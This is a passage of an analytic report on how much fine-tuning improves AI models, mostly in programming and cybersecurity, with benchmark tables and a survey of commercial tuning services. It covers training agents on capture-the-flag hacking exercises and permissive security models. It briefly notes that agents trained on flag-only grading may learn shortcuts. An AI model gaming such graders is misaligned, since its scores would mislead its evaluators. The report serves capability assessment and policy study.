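### When the base model has already had the training

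The general models in OpenAI's comparisons had already had a great deal of coding training, which is a separate problem that better tests wouldn't solve. OpenAI says it trained the reasoning model underneath GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on agent tasks in software engineering. Other companies also train their general models on software tasks. *SWE-RM* (2025) lists the general models GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among models whose developers used reinforcement learning on such tasks, with feedback from running the code.

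Suppose a general model would score 40% on a coding test without any special training in programming. Its developer adds a large amount of such training and raises the score to 70%, then trains a separate coding version that reaches 72%. The published gain over the base model is 2 points, but coding training has added 32 points in total. (These numbers are invented, since no large developer has published scores for the same frontier model with and without its coding training.)

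The early results show that the gain from fine-tuning depends heavily on the starting model. GPT-J, a general model from outside OpenAI, had 6 billion weights, and about 8% of its training text was code from GitHub. It solved 11.4% of the HumanEval problems, while OpenAI's 12-billion-weight GPT model solved none. If OpenAI's model had been trained on a similar share of code, Codex's gain over it would probably have looked smaller, even though Codex might have been just as good.

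The small gains of GPT-5.2-Codex therefore suggest that OpenAI had already done most of the useful training before it made the separate version. They don't show that specialised training does little. A company might worry less about customers training the same model further on ordinary programming, because there is less left for them to add. But the small gains are much weaker evidence of how much customers could add in a field that the company has deliberately kept out of its training.

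Even in programming, fine-tuning improved results on tasks that the general model's training had apparently covered less well. GPT-5-Codex gained ten times as many points on refactoring as on SWE-bench Verified. Kimi K2.5 had already been trained on a lot of code, but it still gained 11 to 14 points on Terminal-Bench when Cursor adapted it.

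## How much has fine-tuning added in cybersecurity?

Cybersecurity draws on many of the same skills as programming. Its tests fall into two very different kinds. Some measure what a model knows about security and how well it analyses written reports. In others, the model gets a terminal and has to break into something.

Root-cause mapping, one of the tests in CTIBench, measures knowledge and analysis, not the ability to find flaws or attack systems. The model reads a description of a software flaw from CVE, a public catalogue of known flaws. It then has to name the flaw's type from CWE, a catalogue of general types of weakness. For example, if a web page passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, the right answer is CWE-89, SQL injection.

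Agentic tests mostly use "capture the flag" exercises, which people also solve for practice and in competitions. The organisers hide a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. The model gets a description of the exercise, sometimes a few files, and a Linux terminal. It works as an agent, as in SWE-bench, and succeeds only if it finds the flag before it runs out of turns.

A model can do well on tests of security knowledge but badly on tests of attack or defence. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reports that the developers of CAIBench, a collection of more than 10,000 tasks of both kinds, found that security knowledge didn't translate into an ability to attack or defend.

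### What Cisco's security model learned

Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B by training the raw 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 8 billion tokens of security text. It then turned the result into an Instruct model, which answers directly, and a Reasoning model, released in January 2026, which works through a problem first. Cisco trained the Reasoning model on about 2 million worked examples, a little over a quarter of them about security, and then with reinforcement learning (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*).

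They compared both versions with Meta's own chat version of Llama and with newer general models. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Foundation-Sec Instruct | Foundation-Sec Reasoning | Qwen3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause mapping | 53.1 | 70.4 | 75.3 | 54.2 | 72.8 |
| The same task with newer flaws | 47.3 | 61.6 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 70.1 |
| Attack techniques in threat reports | 13.2 | 35.8 | 49.1 | 40.8 | 57.8 |
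| Threat intelligence questions | 60.7 | 65.0 | 69.1 | 64.9 | 81.9 |
| Estimating how severe a flaw is | 81.1 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 90.3 |
| Multi-step threat questions | 33.5 | 36.4 | 41.1 | 39.5 | 64.3 |
| MMLU-Security | 76.8 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 84.6 | 93.2 |
| CyberMetric | 85.1 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 90.3 | 94.1 |
| SecBench | 74.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 83.5 | 88.8 |
| SecEval | 83.2 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 92.3 |

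The Reasoning version beat Llama on eight of the ten tests, but some of that lead comes from reasoning training, which Llama 3.1 didn't have. The Instruct version is a better guide to what the security material added. It gained 17 points on root-cause mapping and 23 on recognising attack techniques, although the techniques test has only 60 items. On the four broad security exams at the bottom of the table, its score changed by half a point or less. Cisco's training seems to have taught the model the catalogues analysts use, but barely changed its general knowledge of security.

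CVE entries are public, so the model could have seen some of the answers in training. Cisco checked for this by building a second mapping test from recent entries, mostly from 2025. Llama and the Reasoning version both scored 5 to 6 points lower on it, but the Reasoning version's gain over Llama was about the same (23 points, compared with 22). Memorised answers therefore can't explain much of the improvement.

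GPT-5 beat the small model on eight of the ten tests. The small model led by 2.5 points on root-cause mapping, but its 0.3-point lead on the newer flaws was within the variation between runs. Qwen3 8B, a general reasoning model of the same size, beat the small model on five tests, including all four broad exams. As with Llama 3 and Meditron in medicine, switching to a newer general model would have helped more on those exams than the security training did.

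### IBM's claim to have beaten larger models

IBM's CyberPal 2.0 shows larger gains from better base models. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on security questions with detailed answers. They started with an earlier IBM collection of 403,000 examples, many with very short answers. Security experts defined the steps a good answer to each type of question should contain, and a larger language model rewrote the answers to follow those steps, using documents it found on the web.

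| Base model | Average of nine tests | Remaining errors removed | Root-cause mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 65.2 → 72.7 | 22% | 50.0 → 81.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.9 → 80.4 | 42% | 63.3 → 86.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 69.6 → 81.8 | 40% | 70.5 → 86.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.9 → 80.3 | 32% | 69.0 → 87.4 |

IBM trained its Qwen-based models from the raw versions of Qwen but compared them with Qwen's finished versions, with reasoning switched on. This is a more demanding test than comparing them with the raw versions.

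More than half of the smallest model's gain came from rewriting the answers. The original collection raised its average by 3.4 points and the rewritten one by 7.5. Having another model rewrite the answers in mediocre training data may therefore make the data considerably more useful.

The average gains would probably be smaller on a different set of tests. IBM's researchers had introduced four of the nine tests themselves, in the earlier project that produced the original training examples. The 8-billion-weight model gained an average of 19 points on those four and about 10 on the other five. On CyberMetric, one of the broad exams that Cisco also used, none of the four models gained more than 1.4 points, and the largest model's score fell slightly.

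Levi and colleagues also tried a more practical task, in which each model read a real threat report and chose the attack technique it described. The gains ranged from about 3 to 9 points. These gains are useful, but for the three larger models they're well below the average gain on the nine tests.

IBM claims that the largest CyberPal model beat GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and Sec-Gemini v1, Google's experimental security model, at root-cause mapping. All four were already old when the paper appeared at a conference in 2026, but newer general models haven't improved much on this task. In Cisco's tests, GPT-5 scored only 2 points higher than o3-mini.

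An independent test casts more doubt on the claim. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) ran the same CyberPal model on root-cause mapping and got 72.8, compared with IBM's 87.4. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4, scored 73.1 in the same test. They switched off reasoning wherever they could, which may have been unfair to a model that IBM had trained to write out its reasoning, but they also switched it off for the general models.

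Differences in testing can change the score of an unmodified model too. On root-cause mapping, Qwen3 8B scored 63.3 when IBM tested it, 54.2 when Cisco did and 53.5 when Ovadia and colleagues did. A 10-point lead over a general model is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning helped if the two scores come from different papers.

### Starting from a finished model

Ovadia and colleagues at the company Dream also trained two security models. The larger one is especially relevant to commercial fine-tuning because they started from the finished version of Qwen3 32B, much as a customer would. Its average over 13 security scores rose from 54.6 to 63.2, which cut its errors by 19%. The smaller one, trained from a raw model, scored 61.7, compared with 48.6 for the finished Qwen3 8B.

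Both models scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 61.2. This doesn't measure the gap to the best general model, since OpenAI sells stronger models and Dream tested GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. Testing without reasoning may also have lowered the Qwen models' scores. On the threat intelligence questions, Qwen3 8B scored 58.2 in Dream's test and 64.9 in Cisco's, which allowed reasoning. Dream's 8-billion-weight model scored 79.3, which is still a large gain over Cisco's figure, but about a third smaller than the gain in Dream's own comparison.

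Dream used a fairly small collection of security documents and had a language model turn them into explanations, textbook chapters and short questions. For comparison, it trained another copy of Qwen on about twice as much unprocessed security text, followed by the same supervised fine-tuning. That copy improved, but it did worse than Dream's model on nearly every test. The use of unprocessed text may partly explain why PubMed papers added so little to the medical models.

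The gains mostly disappeared when the task was to find flaws in code. PrimeVul pairs a vulnerable function with its repaired version and tests whether a model can tell them apart. When the models reasoned step by step, Dream's smaller model scored 15%, compared with 13% for Qwen3 8B, and the larger one scored 15%, compared with 16% for its base model. GPT-5.4-mini scored only 10.1% under the same conditions, so the test is hard for general models as well.

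Dream's security training made later training more effective. Further training on PrimeVul's practice examples improved Dream's models more than the original Qwen models. In reinforcement learning on three other security tasks, the smaller Dream model stayed ahead of Qwen3 8B throughout. Someone who wants a narrow skill could therefore benefit from starting with a broader security model, even if that model lacks the skill. Ovadia and colleagues caution that they tested knowledge and structured analysis, but not long tasks with tools.

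### Solving exercises with a terminal

Agentic tests are closer to what an attacker would need. Two studies from a group led by Terry Yue Zhuo at Monash University and Amazon used the same base models and the same 323 exercises. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 9,464 simulated sessions in which one language model played a competitor and another imitated the terminal. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used only 486 sessions, but took them from exercises that actually ran.

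The table shows the share of exercises that each model solved in one attempt.

| Exercises | Qwen3 32B | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (school level, 91) | 65.9% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| NYU CTF Bench (university level, 192) | 4.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 18.2% |
| Cybench (professional level, 40) | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| All 323 | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% | 39.0% |

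Cyber-Zero's training removed about 15% of the remaining errors and multiplied the odds of success by 1.8. On the university exercises, the number solved rose from 9 to 26. The overall gain is too large to attribute to chance, but the Cybench result alone is weak evidence, because the number solved rose only from 2 to 7 out of 40. Before training, Qwen's 14-billion-weight model had solved 5 of those 40, more than the larger model, which shows how much chance can affect results on a set this small.

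The smaller collection of examples worked nearly as well for the largest model. CTF-Dojo's 486 sessions helped it solve 32 more exercises, and Cyber-Zero's 9,464 sessions helped it solve 37 more. For smaller models, CTF-Dojo produced only about 60% of the gain that Cyber-Zero did. An ordinary customer could easily obtain a few hundred good examples, so a company can't assume that only a very large upload could change a model's performance.

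DeepSeek-V3, a general open-weight model, produced all the Cyber-Zero sessions and many of those for CTF-Dojo. It solved 30.3% of the exercises, slightly less than either of the trained Qwen models. It solved 12 of the university exercises, fewer than half as many as the model trained with Cyber-Zero. The trained models could outperform DeepSeek-V3 because the researchers kept only successful sessions, and because solutions published by human competitors had helped to produce many of them. So the strongest general model, which has no better model to learn from, could still learn from its own successes and from people.

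### When training restores an ability

One of Cyber-Zero's largest gains is among the least informative, because much of it was the recovery of an ability the model's predecessor already had. A programming model with 7 billion weights went from solving 0% of the exercises to 16.7% after the security training. But this model was itself a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which solves 10.8% of the same exercises. That earlier fine-tuning had apparently left the model unable to work in a security exercise at all, perhaps because it expected a different set of tools.

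The same effect is smaller in the 32-billion-weight version. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 23.2% of the exercises. The model solved 12.7% after the programming training and 26.3% after the security training. The security training therefore added 13.6 points, but the final model scored only 3 points higher than Qwen2.5-Coder. When Zhuo and colleagues gave the same security training directly to a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, which also started at 23.2%, it gained 4.6 points and finished slightly higher.

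Qwen3 32B started with almost the same score, 22.0%, and gained 11.4 points. Testing the models before fine-tuning wouldn't have shown that one would gain more than twice as much as the other. A plausible explanation is that the newer model already had more of the necessary skills but couldn't yet use them in this setting.

### How far behind were the trained models?

Cyber-Zero's best model was 5.6 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and CTF-Dojo's was 7.1 points behind. Both outscored much larger open-weight general models, including Kimi K2, which solved 25.1%. But the gap to the best general model of August 2025 was probably wider, because the comparison doesn't include Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May.

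General models had already improved a lot on the easiest exercises. GPT-4 solved 40 of the original 100 InterCode-CTF exercises in 2023, while Qwen3 32B solved about two thirds of a slightly smaller set two years later without any of this security training. The two models ran with different software, so better tools may explain some of the improvement. Even so, the harder exercises are now the better place to look for further gains.

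Scoring creates another uncertainty, because the grader in these exercises checks only the flag and not how the model found it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* points out that researchers who train the next model on every session that ends with the right flag may also train it on any shortcuts those sessions contain. Such a model could score higher on exercises without becoming much better at attacking real systems.

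*Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports gains on a larger test, CyberGym, which has about 1,500 tasks based on flaws in real software. A seven-person independent team trained three open-weight models on 164,269 recorded sessions. On average, the models improved over their starting models by 23.76% on CyberGym and by 10.49% on capture-the-flag exercises.

The paper's summary doesn't make clear whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. The model, called Feyospace-s1, succeeded on 63.24% of CyberGym tasks. Assuming it improved by the average amount, it started at about 39% if the figures are percentage points, or about 51% if they are relative increases. Either would be a substantial gain for a small team. Its score put it tenth on CyberGym's public ranking on 1 September 2026, and first among models of similar size.

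Fine-tuning seems to have helped much more here than it did for Wallace and colleagues, whose fine-tuning of gpt-oss brought no clear gain on professional-level exercises. gpt-oss was already stronger than Qwen3 32B in many respects, so there may have been fewer easy improvements left.

### OpenAI's security models

OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a fine-tuned version of GPT-5.4, in April 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes it as trained to be "cyber-permissive", meaning it refuses fewer security requests. 9to5Mac quotes OpenAI as saying that it also fine-tuned the model for additional abilities. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) gives the example of analysing compiled software without its source code.

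It isn't clear how much of this was new skill. In May, OpenAI said that approved defenders could use the general GPT-5.5 for the same kind of analysis once it relaxed the automatic filters that block risky requests. GPT-5.5 is newer and may be better at this. But some of what looked like a new ability in April may have been one that the general model already had but the filters blocked.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was "primarily trained to be more permissive" and wasn't meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI didn't expect it to do better on every security test. The announcement gives no scores for the two models on the same test, so readers can't use it to estimate how much fine-tuning added.

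OpenAI offers three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with its usual restrictions. Approved defenders get the same model with looser filters, and a smaller group gets the fine-tuned GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. OpenAI recommends the general model with looser filters for most security work. This suggests that the fine-tuned model isn't much better at that work, although safety is also a reason to restrict the more permissive model.

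OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. To find out how much the fine-tuning added, they would also need to compare it with a version of GPT-5.4 that doesn't refuse requests, because refusals could distort the comparison, as they could with GPT-Rosalind.

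## How much have customers gained from commercial fine-tuning services?

OpenAI could train its biology and security models however it liked because it owned the underlying models. A customer who pays to fine-tune a closed model chooses the training data, but the provider decides most of the training method.

### What the customer controls

A customer chooses the examples and can change three training settings listed in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*: how many times training goes through the examples, how many examples are used for each update, and how large the updates are. The customer never receives the new model's weights but can train it again on other examples, building on earlier training through a series of small jobs.

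Microsoft trains customers' models with LoRA, the method Jeong and colleagues used on their practice questions. A language model stores its weights in large tables. LoRA leaves a table $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns unchanged, and learns two much thinner tables, $B$ and $A$, whose product the model adds to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

The matrix $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, so training adjusts $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. If $d$ and $k$ were both 4,096 and $r$ were 16, that would be about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. Google uses similar add-ons, called adapters, and customers can choose their size, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

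The owner of an open-weight model can train all its weights. Google also sells this kind of training for open models such as Llama 3.1, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* says it can potentially produce higher quality than LoRA. The owner can also continue pretraining on raw text or change the training objective, as Baichuan's developers did.

Price limits customers less than one might expect. OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens to fine-tune GPT-4o in 2024. At that rate, training on the 8 billion tokens of security text that Cisco used would have cost $200,000, a fifth of the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for an attacker. But OpenAI and Microsoft designed their services for much smaller sets of questions and answers, and Microsoft limits each file to less than 512 MB.

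Some services also offer reinforcement learning. Google Cloud lets customers combine up to 16 scoring functions, including Python programs and a checker that runs as the customer's own web service. Google says a few dozen to a few hundred questions are often enough. Among these services' customers, those with a private checker probably have the best chance of adding an ability that the provider's own tests missed.

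Supervised fine-tuning can also mean giving up some of a model's reasoning. When a customer tunes a Gemini model this way, the training examples include final answers but not the reasoning that leads to them. In late 2025, Google Cloud advised customers to turn reasoning off for tuned tasks, or down to its lowest setting. That makes the model cheaper to run, but to learn whether tuning helped on a hard problem, a customer should compare the tuned model with the original at full reasoning effort.

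### Teaching a model new facts

The clearest independent test of these services is *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024). Wu, Wu and Zou paid to fine-tune three OpenAI models and two Google models on facts that the models couldn't have known or that contradicted what they had learned. They then tested whether the models could use a new fact or only repeat it.

Wu and colleagues used four kinds of training material. They took news facts from Associated Press articles of September 2024 and kept only those that GPT-4o got wrong. They invented people with random names, such as Falekefud Rabajevu, and attributes such as weight and occupation. For medicine, they used real changes to clinical guidelines. For programming, they made up new names for functions in Scikit-Learn, a popular Python library.

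They trained each model on 150 questions about the invented people and 50 questions of each other kind, going through the questions up to 30 times. Then they asked the models the training questions again, along with new ones that depended on the same facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
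| News, same question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented people, same question | 100 | 99 | 91 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented people, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Renamed functions, same question | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Renamed functions, in a line of code | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Medical guidelines, same question | 96 | 60 | 72 | 16 | 26 |
| Medical guidelines, applied to a patient | 54 | 36 | 30 | 16 | 22 |

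OpenAI's models memorised nearly everything outside medicine, but often couldn't apply it. GPT-4o learned that the temperature at the first pitch in Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103°F. When the researchers reworded the question, it answered 93. When they kept the wording but moved the date to 2025, it answered 103 again, although that date was still in the future.

The models did no better at drawing conclusions from what they had learned. On questions about whether an invented person weighed more than 150 pounds, fine-tuning raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 38% to 45%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. On questions that required comparing two people, GPT-4o gained 5 percentage points and the other two OpenAI models got worse.

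Wu and colleagues report average scores of 37% for applying new facts and 19% for applying updated ones. These averages include the Gemini models, which had hardly learned the training questions. For the OpenAI models alone, the averages in the table are about 60% and 25%. The Gemini models mostly produced replies disclaiming any knowledge of the person, and the researchers suspect that Google's training was too weak to change this. They used the default adapter size, so a larger adapter might have worked better.

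The medical scores probably overstate what the models learned. Some of the patient questions have yes-or-no answers that a model can guess, and the results table has no scores from before training. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 22% of the patient questions right after memorising only about a quarter of the guidelines. GPT-4o started from zero on the news questions by design, so its 56% is a real gain over the base model.

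GPT-4o mini learned better than GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models memorise new information more easily, but the default settings may instead have suited the smaller model better. Wu and colleagues tried other batch sizes and learning rates on a small scale and saw no improvement, but OpenAI discloses too little about its fine-tuning method to settle the question.

Customers could probably do better with more effort. Wu and colleagues tried four ways of presenting the news facts, such as hiding one word in a sentence for the model to fill in, and plain questions and answers worked best. But they tested each format separately. A customer could have a language model rewrite each source in several forms before uploading it, as Dream did for its security models. Training on several versions of each fact might have taught GPT-4o to recognise it when worded differently, though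 Dream trained open-weight models, which gave it more freedom over the method.

Fine-tuning may also be the wrong tool for isolated facts. A hospital can instead put the current guideline in the prompt, which Wu and colleagues didn't test. They point out that models sometimes ignore such text, especially when it contradicts what they learned in pretraining, and that long prompts cost more. The study also provides little evidence about skills. Renaming a function tests whether a model can replace one word with another, which is very different from learning to find faults in software over thousands of graded attempts.

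### OpenAI's customer cases

The gains OpenAI has advertised are mostly in skills. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) presents two customer success stories. Cosine, a company that makes programming software, fine-tuned GPT-4o on records of software engineers at work and built it into an agent called Genie. Genie solved 43.8% of SWE-bench Verified, the highest score at the time. On the full SWE-bench it scored 30.08%, against a previous record of 19.27%.

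Distyl, which builds AI systems for large companies, came first on BIRD-SQL, a test of whether a model can turn a question in ordinary language into a database query that returns the right data. Its system scored 71.83%, ahead of systems built on IBM's Granite coding model (70.37%) and Gemini (69.03%). Humans scored 92.96%.

Neither result measures the gain from fine-tuning, because OpenAI gives no score for ordinary GPT-4o inside the same system. Genie could look through a project and work on it in steps, and part of its training taught it to write changes in a format that programmers can apply directly. Distyl's system rephrased the question, reasoned in steps and corrected its own mistakes. Good prompts can make a model do all of this without any training. Distyl's lead of 1.5 points over the next system is small enough that any part of the design could explain it. Genie's lead of 10.8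 points over the earlier record on the full SWE-bench is larger, but that record belonged to a different system.

OpenAI later offered some customers Agent RFT, a reinforcement learning service in which the model called tools during training and received rewards that the customer defined. Zi describes the service in *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, a talk for software developers. The successes in the talk include large savings from stopping the model's occasional very long loops, which lowers a customer's bill but doesn't show that the model can solve new problems.

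### OpenAI closes its service

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told customers that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used the service could no longer start using it. From 2 July, OpenAI also shut out those that hadn't used a tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

By early January 2027, OpenAI will have few models left for customers to fine-tune. Its guide lists only GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions for supervised fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models due for retirement, tuned copies of GPT-4.1 nano were to stop working on 23 October 2026, as were those of o4-mini, the reasoning model that customers could train with reinforcement learning. In October, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and the GPT-4o models would shut down on 14 January 2027 along with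 all their tuned versions, about a week after the last day on which customers can train GPT-4.1.

OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, which the software company Tessl quotes on its blog. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". Its guide recommends supervised fine-tuning for classification, nuanced translation, fixed output formats and cases where the model fails to follow instructions. If a new model can do these tasks and follow instructions when prompted, most customers have no reason to pay for training.

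However, OpenAI's reason for the closure doesn't concern specialist knowledge. A model can follow a format perfectly without containing any information about a company's unpublished experiments, and following instructions better doesn't make it harder to train. OpenAI's own biology training had raised GPT-5.5's score on laboratory procedures by 7 points. We can therefore infer from the closure what ordinary customers were buying, but very little about how much a customer with good data could have improved a model.

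OpenAI may also have had other reasons for winding down fine-tuning. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer suspected that the company was short of processors. Another developer, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, thought it might be saving money. These are guesses, but companies do close products for such reasons even when the products work.

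### What customers can still tune

Google has been expanding its fine-tuning service while OpenAI closes its own. Google fully released supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and two smaller models on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. These releases suggest that Google still expects demand for tuned models, which weakens the idea that better general models have made fine-tuning pointless.

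Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models separately. In February 2026, it said that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It also extended the use of both models, letting existing customers keep training GPT-4o until at least the end of September and run their tuned copies until 31 March 2027. In May, Microsoft's list of models available for tuning also included the GPT-4.1 models, o4-mini and four open-weight models. By June, it also offered reinforcement learning on GPT-5, but only by invitation.

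The table shows how far these models were behind the same developer's newest ones.

| Service | Most advanced models open to tuning | Newer general models by then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | GPT-4.1, for existing customers only | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | o4-mini and GPT-4.1; GPT-5 by invitation | GPT-5.5 |
| Google, November 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon |

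OpenAI's recommended replacements give a rough idea of how far its tunable models lag behind its current range. It recommends GPT-6 Luna to customers losing GPT-4.1, the best model they can still fine-tune, and to those losing GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. For GPT-5 itself, it recommends the larger GPT-6.1 Sol. Price probably influenced these recommendations as well as ability, but they suggest that OpenAI considers GPT-4.1 comparable to the cheaper models in its current range.

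Google's gap is smaller because Gemini 3.8 Flash is only one generation old, although it comes from Google's faster and cheaper line. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and its launch notes describe their features at length without mentioning fine-tuning. Customers had already faced this kind of delay with Gemini 3. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a forum post from the first half of 2026, came from a customer running a product on a tuned copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down on 17 June. The customer wanted to move to Gemini 3 but couldn't yet tune any model in that generation.

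## Have the gains narrowed as general models improved?

The customer with a tuned copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro may have found that an ordinary Gemini 3 did the job just as well. A better general model can make an old tuned one obsolete in this way even if tuning the new model would help as much as ever. With $A$, $B$ and $F$ again standing for the scores of the adapted model, its base and the best general model,

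$$A-F=(A-B)-(F-B).$$

The last term is the gap between the base model and the frontier. When this gap grows, a specialised model falls behind even if fine-tuning adds as much as before.

Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, followed this pattern. In 2021, Codex gained 28.8 points over its GPT base and led GPT-J, the best general model in the comparison, by 17.4. In 2023, the Python version of Code Llama gained 23.2 points over Llama 2 but scored 23.7 below GPT-4. Codex and Code Llama were about the same size, and in each case the training removed about 29% of the base model's errors, so by that measure it was as effective in 2023 as in 2021. Code Llama trailed GPT-4 because GPT-4 was 47 points ahead of Llama 2.

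### Results across the fields

In chemistry, adapted models have done very badly on one independent test. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 open-weight models on 5,111 questions about the structure of molecules. The questions used SMILES, a way of writing a molecule as a line of text (CCO is ethanol). Models had to count features such as rings, identify the atoms in them, or write a molecule that met certain conditions. A program computed the correct answers directly from the structures, so memorised data was little help.

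Eleven of the models were chemistry specialists. The best of them, ChemDFM-R-14B, scored 8.7%, while the larger gpt-oss model scored 47.5% at its high reasoning setting. ChemDFM-R was also the only specialist to beat its base model, and the gain was small. On average, the chemistry models were 18 percentage points less likely than their base models to give an answer of the right type, such as a whole number for a count.

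Another specialised model, ether0, scored 17.5% on writing molecules, a task that resembles part of its training, but 0.1% on locating atoms. The test leaves out reactions and properties such as toxicity, so some of these models may still be useful for their intended work.

The next table lists comparisons from all five fields. Gains and gaps are in percentage points, except in the two medical rows that use win rates. Each gap is measured against the best general model in the same comparison, which wasn't always the best available. "Weak" marks a pair that fails at least one condition of a fair comparison.

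| Field | Adapted model | Base model | Gain over base | Gap to best general model | Measured by | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | ten models, 2023–24 | Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral | better on 9% of knowledge comparisons, worse on 35% | not measured | Jeong and colleagues | fair |
| Medicine | MedGemma 27B, 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | +0.041 (win rate) | −0.161 | Warner and colleagues | weak: different temperatures |
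| Medicine | Baichuan-M3, 2026 | Qwen3 235B | −0.005 checkable, +0.052 open-ended (win rates) | −0.065 and −0.071 | Warner and colleagues | fair |
| Biology | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | +1.2 to +7.4 | ahead on one test, without Claude | OpenAI | weak: own tests, refusals not separated |
| Chemistry | eleven models, tested 2026 | various | one slightly higher, the rest lower | −38.8 for the best | Bartmann and colleagues | fair, but only open-weight rivals |
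| Programming | Codex 12B, 2021 | GPT 12B | +28.8 | +17.4 | Chen and colleagues | fair |
| Programming | Code Llama Python 13B, 2023 | Llama 2 13B | +23.2 | −23.7 | Meta; OpenAI for GPT-4 | gain fair, gap weak |
| Programming | GPT-5.2-Codex, Dec. 2025 | GPT-5.2 | +0.8 to +1.8 | not measured | OpenAI | weak: differences too small |
| Programming | Qwen3 30B trained on GitHub tasks, 2026 | Qwen3 30B Instruct | +42.0 | −16.9 | its developers | weak: faulty test |
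| Programming | Composer 2, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | +10.9 | −4.8 | Cursor; Kimi's developers for the base | weak: two test set-ups |
| Cybersecurity | Foundation-Sec Instruct, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | +17.3 on root-cause mapping, +0.2 on MMLU-Security | −2.6 and −16.2 | Yang and colleagues | weak: compared with Meta's chat version |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber-Zero 32B, Aug. 2025 | Qwen3 32B | +11.4 | −5.6 | Zhuo and colleagues | gain fair, gap too small |

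Specialised models have lost most of their leads over the best general model. In medicine, GPT-4 had outscored Med-PaLM 2 by the end of 2023. In programming, models adapted by outsiders were well behind by 2023. OpenAI's separate coding models stayed slightly ahead of its general ones until GPT-5.4, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was ahead of GPT-5.5 but lost its lead when GPT-6 Astra came out. In chemistry and in security exercises, the adapted models in the table never had a lead. The exceptions are narrow tasks, such as naming the type of a software flaw, where a model with 8 billion weights still matches GPT-5.

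OpenAI could keep a lead for longer because it adapted its own best models. These were already at or near the frontier, so even a small gain put the adapted model ahead. A customer who can fine-tune a frontier model starts from the same place. The large deficits in the table mostly come from small open-weight models that teams adapted, so they are no reason to expect a customer tuning a frontier model to fall short of the frontier.

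The table is much less helpful for judging whether the gain over the base model has shrunk. The largest gain and some of the smallest are from 2026. The teams used different data, methods and tests, and some started from raw models while others started from finished ones. Isolating the effect of a better base model would require giving several base models the same training.

### The same training on old and new models

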